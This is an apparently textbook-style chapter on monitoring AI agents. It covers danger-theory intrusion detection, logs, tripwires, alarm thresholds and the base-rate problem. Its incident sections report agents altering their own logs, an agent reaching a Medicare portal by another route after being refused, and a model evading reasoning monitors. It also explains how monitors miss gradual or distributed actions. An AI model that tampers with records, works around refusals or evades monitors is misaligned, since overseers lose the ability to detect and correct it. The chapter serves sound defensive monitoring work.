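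Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, describe where the self–non-self theory and danger theory make different predictions. The self–non-self theory predicts an immune response to something foreign but harmless, while danger theory predicts a response to part of the body that has become dangerous. In each case, the other theory predicts no response.

Computer scientists saw a use for the idea in intrusion detection, the search for attackers in a computer network. *Danger Theory* (Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues, 2003) discusses programs modelled on the older theory. They generated detectors at random, discarded any that matched normal connections, and treated whatever the rest matched as suspect. Real networks had too much normal traffic to cover, and it kept changing. Only a minority of the unfamiliar traffic was harmful, and some familiar traffic was harmful too, such as an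 attack by an employee.

Aickelin and colleagues proposed looking for signs of damage and sorting alerts into two types. The first covers actions that may be legitimate but could also be preparation for an attack, such as checking which machines on a network respond. The second covers actual harm, such as a service that has stopped working. An alert of the first type becomes much more serious when one of the second type follows it. They also wanted a sensor that finds strong signs of an intrusion to activate nearby sensors, for example on other web servers in the same network.

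They did not claim that Matzinger was right about immunology, and said their approach didn't depend on her being right. Pradeu and Cooper found her idea of danger hard to pin down, and thought the theory was clearer and easier to test as a claim about damage. If someone's immune system reacts to harmless pollen, a defender of the theory can answer that the immune system "sees" the pollen as dangerous, but that answer is circular. An operator can make the same mistake by treating an alarm as its own evidence that something dangerous happened.

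Damage is better evidence of danger than novelty is, but it comes later. Aickelin and colleagues wanted their danger signals to appear after only a limited attack, but even then some harm has occurred. A danger signal can also fail to appear. *The danger theory of immunity revisited*, a review of medical evidence, examines how cancer cells and some viruses suppress the molecules that would reveal them.

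### The dendritic cell algorithm

The best-known program from this work is named after dendritic cells, which collect material from the body's tissues, along with signals about the state of the tissue, and present both to other immune cells. The prototype that Greensmith and colleagues presented in 2005 had more than ten settings and relied heavily on random choices, which made it hard to analyse. *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) describes a simpler version with three settings and no random choices.

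The algorithm receives suspects and signals separately. In the test, the suspects were programs running on a computer. Each time a program made a request to the operating system, the algorithm stored the program's identification number in one of 100 artificial cells, taking the cells in turn. Once a second, all the cells also received two signals, each on a scale from 0 to 50. The danger signal, D, was the rate at which the computer sent out network packets. The safe signal, S, was high when that rate was steady.

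Each cell keeps a running total, k, to which it adds

D − 2S

every second. A safe signal therefore counts twice as much as a danger signal of the same size. Each cell also has a lifespan, from which it subtracts D + S. When the lifespan runs out, the cell reports its total and its collected suspects, and then starts again. A positive total means that the suspects were active in a dangerous period. The cells have different lifespans, so they cover periods of different lengths.

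During heavy, irregular traffic with D = 40 and S = 5, a cell with a lifespan of 90 adds 30 to its total and uses up 45 of its lifespan each second, so after two seconds it reports a total of 60. After two quiet seconds with D = 5 and S = 40, the same cell would report −150. A suspect's score is the share of its appearances that fall in reports with a positive total. A program that appears nine times in the first report and once in the second scores 0.9.

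The test data came from a remote session in which somebody ran nmap, a program that scans other machines for services. The data contained about 25,000 suspect entries but only 38 pairs of signals. Greensmith and Aickelin set the threshold at 0.69, the ratio of danger to safe signals in the data.

| Program | Role in the session | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nmap | ran the scan | 0.969 |
| pts | parent process of the scan | 0.830 |
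| bash | the user's command shell | 0.623 |
| sshd | provided the remote connection | 0.202 |

All four programs scored on the expected side of the threshold. The result for bash was fairly close, because the score measures which programs were active when the danger signal was high, and the user had started the scan from that shell. Greensmith and Aickelin call bash and pts borderline cases. The test covered only four programs in one recorded session, so it shows that the method can work but gives little idea of how often it would fail. The score also treats a total of −1 the same as one of −200, so the researchers added a second score that uses the size of the totals.

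Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showed mathematically that the algorithm's signal processing is equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers. The expression D − 2S, for example, is the formula of a linear probe with two inputs and the weights 1 and −2, except that the algorithm's designers chose these weights instead of learning them from labelled examples. No choice of weights could classify both very high and very low traffic as dangerous and medium traffic as safe. Stibor and colleagues also found that the boundaries between "safe" and "dangerous" in the different cells are parallel, so adding cells helps little. They concluded that the algorithm was of very limited use for more complex problems.

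The dendritic cell algorithm is now mainly of historical interest, and its tests on port scans predate AI agents by more than a decade, but the problem it addressed remains. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* notes that danger theory still doesn't settle how to tell danger from non-danger, much as the older theory didn't settle how to tell self from non-self. Somebody has to choose the inputs D and S, and for an AI agent that choice depends on what the operator records.

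### The records of an agent's work

Network logs contain the address, time and size of each connection, and the operator can keep them on equipment that the agent can't reach. If the traffic is encrypted, the logs usually don't reveal what the data was, so a 5-megabyte transfer could be a test report or a customer list.

Identity logs are the right place to look for an account that suddenly has administrator rights. They are much less useful when an agent works under an employee's account, because the agent's actions look the same as the employee's. Misuse of a legitimate permission is also hard to find in them. Arora lists an agent's use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose among the four behaviours that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss.

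An attacker's agent and a company's own agent can also look alike. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ advises looking at what happened before and after an attempt to gain access. An attacker typically has to get into one system before moving to the next, and those earlier steps leave records.

Resource logs record processor time, memory, storage and spending. They can reveal work that nobody requested, such as a program that keeps running after the agent has finished its task. But a processor that is busy all night may be running a long test that someone requested, and investigators can't tell the difference from the log alone.

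The agent's written reasoning is the only one of these records that may contain a stated purpose, possibly before the agent acts. For example, an agent may write that it will look for another way into a database because its own account lacks permission. A connection log would not contain that reason. However, the agent may also act for reasons it doesn't write down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that Astra-class models could evade its monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that these findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring.

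How trustworthy these records are depends on where the operator stores them. According to The Indian Express, the investigation into the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 found that roughly a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. An operator should therefore store the logs on a system where the agent has no permission to change anything, and treat any gap in them as a warning signal.

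### A refusal followed by a second route

Some dangers are visible only in the order of an agent's actions. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and messages released in November. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

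In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also says that blocks at the portal were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. Arora thinks the monitoring system should have treated the pattern "was denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag.

There is some doubt about the second of these refusals. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that archived code from the portal directed every visitor to an entry point that required no login, so the agent might have just followed the site's directions. Documents released later make the incident look more serious, because they show that OpenAI had reported a security vulnerability to the government and that the agency's testers had confirmed one on 15 September. However, the documents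 don't fully settle what the portal refused, and neither OpenAI nor the government had published the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote. Both sides agree that the impact was low, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

OpenAI's staff had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. A monitor could have looked for the sequence at the time, but neither part of it is unusual on its own. Agents run into refusals constantly, because pages have moved or a site requires a login, and the task called for a visit to a statistics portal.

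As with the connections and the files, a combination of common events can be rare. For example, an agent's last 1,000 tasks might include 200 with a refusal and 100 with a request to a part of a website that the agent had never used before. An alarm on either event alone would go off often. If the request followed the refusal on the same site in only 2 tasks, an alarm on that sequence would give a person two cases to read.

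Such a rule would still raise false alarms. An AI agent that can't get a table from one agency may legitimately try another, as a human researcher would. The second attempt is suspicious if it gets the agent something it has no permission to have, or if the agent changes its method to get past the refusal. To distinguish these cases, the monitor needs a log that records what the refusal was about, not just "access denied".

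It also needs the whole sequence. The Institute had a record of the failed attempt, and Services Australia (the agency responsible for Medicare) had a record of the visit to the portal. Only OpenAI could have had both, so a network monitor on Medicare's side could not have connected them.

Monitors that judge one action at a time also have trouble with sequences. The Indian Express describes a basic version from the research organisation METR, in which an AI system reviews each action before the agent carries it out, pauses the run if the action seems harmful, and passes it to a person. METR pointed out that an action may fall outside the monitor's criteria or never reach it, and that the monitor may fail to recognise it or the human reviewer may wrongly approve it. A slow series of small attempts is hard to catch for a different reason, because each step may be acceptable on its own. If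 the company's agent had contacted its eleven new addresses on eleven different nights, the monitor that woke the engineer would probably not have raised an alarm. Groups of agents pose the same difficulty. According to Arora, none of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack looked suspicious individually.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is a resource that no legitimate task should touch. The operator sets it up so that any contact with it raises an alarm. An example is a file containing a fake password for an empty database. Because the normal number of contacts is zero, the operator does not need a profile of normal behaviour, and the tripwire works from an agent's first day.

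False alarms are rare but do happen. An agent that searches every file in a project for an outdated web address will open the one with the invented password, and so will a backup program. The operator can reduce false alarms by setting the alarm to go off only when the password is used, which is much harder to explain as an accident than opening the file, but the alarm then comes later.

The main limitation of tripwires is coverage. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 tasks are dangerous, and that 6 of these and 2 of the safe tasks touch the tripwire. Six of the eight alarms are real, so precision is 75%, far higher than most anomaly detectors could reach with so few dangerous tasks. The detection rate is only 30%, because the other 14 dangerous tasks never touched the file. More tripwires would catch some of those if they were placed where a straying agent is likely to go.

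To set a tripwire, an operator also has to write down at least part of what an agent may not do. Arora argues that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations have no written boundary, only a vague sense of good behaviour. Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv similarly told IT Brew that an agent should have a defined scope, and that when it tries to act outside that scope, the company should stop it or ask somebody to decide whether to allow the action. For the agent that updates software libraries, the scope could begin as a list of the two package repositories it is supposed to contact. The colleague who gave it the link-checking task would then have had to extend the list, and the night staff could have seen the change.

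## Choosing the threshold

A written scope that lists the addresses an agent may contact needs no threshold, because the agent either contacts an address outside the list or it doesn't. Probes and anomaly detectors produce scores, so somebody has to choose a threshold for each.

### A budget for false alarms

Suppose the company runs its monitor on 1,000 safe tasks and on 50 dangerous ones it staged as tests. It then counts how many alarms the monitor would have raised at each of four thresholds.

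| Threshold | False alarms (1,000 safe tasks) | Dangers caught (50 dangerous tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 120 (12%) | 46 (92%) |
| 0.80 | 45 (4.5%) | 40 (80%) |
| 0.90 | 9 (0.9%) | 29 (58%) |
| 0.95 | 2 (0.2%) | 15 (30%) |

Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, both real and false. The company therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and a sensible starting point is the number its staff can investigate. If the agent does 300 tasks a night and the engineer has time to investigate three false alarms, the limit is 1% of safe tasks. Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 both stay within that limit, but 0.90 catches nearly twice as many dangers.

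Write R₀(t) for the false-alarm rate at threshold t, R₁(t) for the detection rate and α for the budget. Gao states the design problem as

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α.

Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the best rule when the operator knows how likely every observation is in safe and in dangerous cases, which is to raise an alarm when the observation is more than a certain number of times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. Nobody has those probabilities for an AI agent, so the operator takes the available score and looks for the best threshold t. The criterion doesn't include the base rate, so the operator can apply it without knowing that rate, but the budget alone doesn't determine the precision.

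An operator who can weigh missed dangers against false alarms can instead choose the threshold t that maximises bR₁(t) − cR₀(t), where b is the value of catching dangers and c is the harm from false alarms. With b = 1 and c = 5, the best threshold in the table is 0.80, which gives 0.80 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.575. With c = 20, the best threshold is 0.90. The choice depends heavily on c, which is hard to estimate and which Gao did not measure in his experiments.

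Developers often choose thresholds that trigger alarms easily because they worry more about missing a danger than about false alarms. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors flagged safe trajectories.

### Many chances within one task

The table counts whole tasks, but a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, just as a probe does with the tokens of a long prompt. Suppose it has n chances in a safe task, each with a false-alarm rate of p, and the chances are independent. It stays silent at one step with probability 1 − p and at all n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The task's false-alarm rate is therefore

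1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this gives 22.6% for five chances, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. A developer who tests the monitor on single steps could truthfully report a 5% false-alarm rate, but the engineer would get an alarm on about two of every five safe ten-step tasks.

To keep the false-alarm rate for a ten-step task at 1%, the operator can solve the formula for p, which gives 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1% per step. Such a strict threshold makes the monitor less likely to detect danger at any one step, but a danger that shows in several steps can be caught at any of them. If the monitor has a 30% chance of detecting a danger at each step where it shows, it will catch 83% of dangers that show in five independent steps, but only 30% of those that show in one.

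Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because they share a prompt, a set of files and often a vocabulary. If the word "emergency" in the instructions sets off a probe at step 1, it will probably do so again at step 2. In the extreme case, the same 5% of tasks raise an alarm at all ten steps and the other 95% never do, so the task's rate is also 5%. The opposite extreme is that no task ever raises two alarms. The ten rates then simply add up to 50%. Gao gives the general bounds, which hold for any kind of dependence:

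p ≤ R₀ ≤ min(1, np).

The step rate alone therefore leaves the task rate anywhere between 5% and 50%, and testing more single steps doesn't narrow this range. A cautious operator can divide the per-task budget by the number of steps. For a ten-step task with a 1% budget, this allows 0.1% per step, and the upper bound guarantees that the task rate won't exceed 1%. If alarms tend to cluster, the resulting threshold will be stricter than necessary.

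A better method is to run the monitor on complete safe tasks and record the highest score from each. The monitor raises an alarm during a task exactly when that task's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the share of safe tasks with a highest score above the threshold is the false-alarm rate per task, however the scores at different steps are correlated.

### How many safe examples a threshold needs

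In the company's test, 9 of 1,000 safe tasks scored above 0.90. With only 20 safe tasks, the company might have seen no false alarms even at a much lower threshold and learned very little about how often they occur.

Suppose the operator takes m safe tasks, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest value of all. Let t* be the score that exactly a share α of all safe tasks would exceed. The threshold breaks the budget only if it ends up below t*, which requires all m tasks to have scored below t*. One task does so with probability 1 − α, and m independent tasks with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the operator needs

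m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False-alarm budget | Safe tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number is roughly 3 divided by the budget. This requirement predates language model monitoring. *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) covers the same kind of error control for problems such as disease diagnosis and spam detection.

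The table gives another reason to measure whole tasks. To certify a rate of 0.1% per step, an operator needs 2,995 independent steps. Steps from one task aren't independent, so the operator may need one step from each of 2,995 tasks. Certifying a rate of 1% per task takes 299 tasks.

At these minimum sizes, the operator has to use the highest score in the set as the threshold. A larger set allows a lower threshold. With 100 safe tasks and a 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score, so one of the 100 would have raised an alarm. With 372, he could use the twelfth-highest, so eleven would have raised an alarm, or 3%. The gap between 3% and 5% allows for bad luck in the sample. If the set is too small for any threshold to qualify, the method sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is then zero, which someone reading a dashboard could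 mistake for success.

Certifying a limit on false alarms does not limit missed dangers. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a false-alarm bound from safe examples and notes that it does not cover misses. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) applies the same sample-size rule to both kinds of error, and its method makes no decisions if either class has too few examples. To certify with 95% confidence that the alarm misses at most 10% of dangers, an operator would therefore need at least 29 dangerous tasks that resemble the real dangers. Most operators would find these much harder to collect than 299 safe tasks.

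### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation treats the safe tasks as independent draws from the same population as the tasks the agent will do later, so fifty nightly runs of the same library update are closer to one example than to fifty. The examples must also actually be safe, since a dangerous task with a high score can raise the threshold. The operator has to finalize the monitor before looking at the examples. If the operator tries twenty versions on the same 59 tasks and keeps the most convenient one, the 95% figure no longer applies.

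Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all tasks. Suppose 80% of the company's tasks are library updates, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and 20% are link checks, with a rate of 4%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.96%, just within a 1% budget. If the mix shifts to half and half, the overall rate rises to 2.1%, although neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

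A change to the model can do more damage, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, changed the models in twelve common ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision. About 43% lost that much after fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights, and 54% did after fine-tuning of a quantized model.

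AUROC understates how much the updates harm an alarm set to a low false-alarm rate. Across all the updates, the probes for high-stakes conversations lost a median of only 0.014 from an AUROC of 0.983, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their detection rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

Duan found that the activations still contained the information, but in a shifted form. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations without labelled examples repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. An operator who repairs a probe this way should also recalibrate its threshold on fresh safe tasks, because the old certificate applied to the scores from before the repair.

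### Gao's four tests

Gao applied these checks to four monitoring problems. One was to recognise high-stakes conversations, using the data from McKenzie and colleagues, and another was to predict, before the first word of the reply, whether a small Llama model would refuse a request.

The other two problems involved agents. AgentDojo is a test environment for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The monitor took its reading just after the agent received the text and predicted whether the agent would follow the planted instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent worked in a browser with SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and before each action the monitor predicted whether the task would fail.

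For each problem, Gao built one monitor that used only visible information such as the text, one that used activations, and one that combined them. He set the thresholds with 95% confidence on safe cases kept separate from the test. He decided beforehand that a monitor should catch at least 80% of positive cases at both a 5% and a 10% budget. He describes the 80% as a rule for this project, not a universal standard.

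| Problem and monitor | Safe cases for the threshold | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, combined | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
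| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

None of the monitors met the 80% requirement at both budgets. Still, adding activations to the text monitor raised the share of high-stakes conversations it caught at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2%. For refusals, the gain was about 11 points. Some of the refusal test requests had appeared in the training data, but the results were similar on the 762 that had not.

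The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. This can happen when a few safe tasks score higher than every dangerous one. Suppose 92 of 100 safe tasks score below 0.5, all the dangerous tasks score 0.6, and the remaining 8 safe tasks score between 0.8 and 0.9. The dangerous task scores higher than the safe one in 92% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms has to be above 0.8, so it catches no dangerous tasks. In his test, Gao also computed the monitor's AUROC over single attempts, but its detection rate over cases with up to ten attempts each.

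Gao treated the ten attempts as a stress test for systems that retry a task, so the threshold had to hold for the highest score among the safe attempts. When he counted fewer attempts and recalibrated, the text monitor caught 35.7% of unsafe cases at the 5% budget with one attempt, 19.4% with three, 9.1% with five and 5.3% with ten. He made this comparison afterwards, and the figure for one attempt represents only 5 of 14 cases. We can therefore learn little from the results about an agent that tries each task once.

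At the 10% budget, the AgentDojo thresholds produced about twice as many false alarms as intended. The activation monitor that read only the last token raised false alarms on 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so on 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The code, model and thresholds had stayed the same, but the test used different user tasks, and Gao concludes that the calibration and test sets did not match.

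The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms were on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases for the AgentDojo test and got 38, so he labels the result as having insufficient support. For the monitor that caught nothing, the two missing cases make little difference, since catching both would have raised its detection rate to only 5%. The small sample matters more for estimating the true rate precisely, because zero out of 38 is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 9%.

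For ST-WebAgentBench, there were only 23 independent safe cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so the monitor raised no alarms at either setting. Gao doesn't count this as a false-alarm rate of zero. He also warns against using the four problems to estimate how often activation monitors fail.

In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal probe specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget made detection much worse.

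### Alarms during a running task

When a monitor scores a task that is still running, how early the score crosses the threshold also matters. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied a simple rule in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model, the verifier, gives a safety score after each step, with lower scores meaning less safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold λ. They count a false alarm once per complete output, so the false alarm rate they control already includes the chance of a false alarm accumulating over steps.

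They set λ in two ways. Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget ε on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. It takes the highest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R̂(λ) is the share of false alarms among n safe examples. With 99 examples and a 5% budget, k false alarms give (k + 1)/100, so the rule allows four. An individual operator may still end up above 5%, because only the average is guaranteed. The stricter method keeps the rate within the budget for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, as in the calculation with 59 tasks. For 99 examples and 95% confidence, that calculation would allow just one false alarm.

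Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple rule with a sequential test from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). After each step, this test divides the probability of the scores so far in a failing run by their probability in a successful one. If each new score is three times as likely in a failing run, independently of the others, the ratio goes from 3 to 9 to 27. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which happens here at the third step. The threshold is 20 because the ratio in a successful run behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long they play.

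In practice, classifiers trained on past runs estimate the ratio, and their errors can break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also offer a version that sets the threshold from the highest ratios in successful calibration runs.

The comparison covered two collections of harmful outputs and two language models' solutions to mathematical problems. All the monitors stayed within their false-alarm budgets except the sequential test with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% budgets on one of the models. On the mathematical problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions than the simple rule, but much later. The simple rule raised its alarms about halfway through.

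That delay is an average over the runs each monitor caught, which can make a better monitor look slow. Suppose monitor A catches four of ten failing runs, each after 30% of the steps, and monitor B catches the same four at the same point and four more after 90%. Monitor A's delay is 30% and monitor B's is 60%, although B was just as early on every run that both caught. Averaging can't fully explain the difference in delay, because on one of the collections of harmful outputs the simple rule caught the most and was also earlier.

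Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite in their own tests. On mathematical problems with a 30% budget, their method stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while every alternative took at least 6.8. On general-knowledge questions with a 40% budget, it caught 78% of failing runs, compared with 36% for a single calibrated threshold. But that threshold raised false alarms on only 12% of successful runs, so it left most of its budget unused. The two teams used different agents and verifiers, and it isn't clear from the evidence which method an operator should prefer. Budgets of 30% or 40% also allow far more false alarms than a person on night duty could handle.

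The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the solving model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, detection at a false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. They also showed that an operator can instead fix the rate of missed dangers and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. This requires labelled unsafe examples, and a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate.

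A high detection rate is of limited use if the alarms come near the end of a run. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a monitor to predict from the steps so far whether an agent's run would fail. With a 10% budget, it caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught 81% to 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but mostly just before the run ended, when there was little left to stop.

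## What an unexpected alarm tells the operator

Even if a monitor raises false alarms on at most 1% of safe tasks, nearly all of its alarms can be false. An engineer who receives an alarm therefore needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the chance that a flagged task is dangerous.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose the company has grown and its agents now do 200,000 tasks a day, of which 20 are dangerous. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each day it raises 16 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones, which is 1% of the 199,980 safe tasks. Only 16 of about 2,016 alarms are real, so precision is 0.8%.

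The general formula comes from counting the same tasks in two ways. Write D for a dangerous task, S for a safe one and A for an alarm, and read the bar in P(D | A) as "given". The share of all tasks that are dangerous and raise an alarm is P(D) × P(A | D). It is also P(A) × P(D | A), the share that raise an alarm times the share of those that are dangerous. Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

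P(D | A) = P(D) P(A | D) / P(A).

Every alarm comes from either a dangerous task or a safe one, so

P(A) = P(D) P(A | D) + P(S) P(A | S).

For the company, P(D | A) is 0.0001 × 0.8 / (0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or about 0.8%. Even if the monitor caught all 20 dangerous tasks, this would rise only to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real at the current 80% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.008%, or one in 12,500 safe tasks.

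In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that false alarms limit how useful a detector can be on a computer network. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the danger is. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Most of the inputs were his own assumptions, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

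An alarm with a precision of 0.8% is still informative, as the odds show. Before the alarm, the odds of danger are 20 to 199,980, or about 1 to 10,000. The alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate (80% / 1% = 80). The odds are then about 80 to 10,000, or 1 to 125. The task is still probably safe, but it is about 80 times as likely to be dangerous as it was before the alarm.

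### When a second check helps

At five minutes each, 2,016 alarms would take 168 hours to read, which is a day's work for 21 people. The company therefore adds a second check that examines each alarm before a person does. It passes on 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 16 | 2,000 | 0.8% |
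| Second check passes 2% of false alarms | 14.4 | 40 | 26% |
| Second check passes 20% of false alarms | 14.4 | 400 | 3.5% |

The last row shows what happens if the same things fool both checks. Suppose the second check, tested on ordinary safe tasks, flags 2% of them. The company might expect it to flag 2% of the first check's false alarms as well. That is correct only if the two checks make their mistakes independently on safe tasks, or in symbols, with A₁ and A₂ for the two alarms,

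P(A₂ | S, A₁) = P(A₂ | S).

The first check's false alarms are safe tasks that look dangerous, so the second check may also flag 20% of them, compared with 2% of ordinary safe tasks. If it flags 90% of dangerous tasks, a second alarm would then multiply the odds of danger by 90 / 20 = 4.5 instead of 90 / 2 = 45. Running the first monitor again on the same data would leave the odds unchanged.

A second signal is worth having if it rarely repeats the first one's mistakes, which can't be judged from its accuracy on ordinary tasks. One word in the question about the emergency exit caused a probe's error, and the same word might cause a language model reading the same text to make the same error. A connection log wouldn't be affected because it doesn't depend on the question's wording. The company can measure how often the two checks make the same mistakes by running the second on alarms that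 staff have already investigated and found to be false. It should also measure how many real alarms are lost, since the two checks together catch only 72% of dangerous tasks.

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages like these. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The investigator may add little if it only rereads the reasoning that the classifiers flagged, because it is then likely to share some of their mistakes.

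### What people find when they check the alarms

The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in a fixed sample of internal data. Reviewers looked at the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes. They confirmed 21 detections, or 3.4%, and classed 561 sessions as authorised work. Another 2 were candidates and 26 needed more context. Even if all 28 turned out to be real, the share would be only about 8%.

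Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, that involved steps similar to those of an attack. Neither the technique an agent used nor the detector's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. The counts are Snowflake's own, and the company doesn't present them as the accuracy to expect in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

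*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false, which looks much better because it means roughly half were real. The researchers ran three families of monitors on two benchmarks and got 510 alarms in the test set, 239 of them false. They then tried to rank the alarms so that a reviewer would see the false ones first.

Their method learns from 40 trajectories per setting that have been verified as safe, plus unlabelled alarms. The monitor accepted all the verified trajectories, whereas false alarms are safe trajectories that it rejected, so a classifier trained simply to tell verified trajectories from alarms would learn to imitate the monitor. The method therefore shifts the internal representation of each verified trajectory towards the boundary between accepted and flagged trajectories, and gives the shifted example less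 weight when the shift is doubtful. During training, it normally pushes alarms below the safe examples in the ranking, but it pushes less hard on alarms that could plausibly be false.

Training runs with different random starting points produced different rankings, so the researchers take each alarm's median position across three runs and train one final model to reproduce that order. Finally, they adjust the order using the alarms' similarity to groups of safe examples and to each other.

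A reviewer with time to read only 27 of the 510 alarms would find about 23 false ones by following this ranking, compared with 17 using the best earlier method of the same type and 18 using a language model that reread each trajectory. Ranking by the monitors' own scores would find 12, and picking at random would find between 12 and 13. The monitors' scores therefore didn't help distinguish real alarms from false ones, which agrees with Snowflake's experience.

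The ranking helps decide the order in which to investigate alarms, and the researchers don't propose using it to close them. On a third benchmark, 94 of the roughly 203 alarms in the top 5% of the list were false, so more than half of the alarms ranked most likely to be false were real.

That third benchmark also shows why these percentages aren't comparable. Only 638 of the 4,054 alarms on it, or 16%, were false. For one monitor, a version of AgentDoG, 45% of the alarms were false on one of the first two benchmarks and 9% on the third, which had different tasks. Benchmark makers deliberately include many dangerous cases, whereas most of the work at Snowflake was ordinary engineering.

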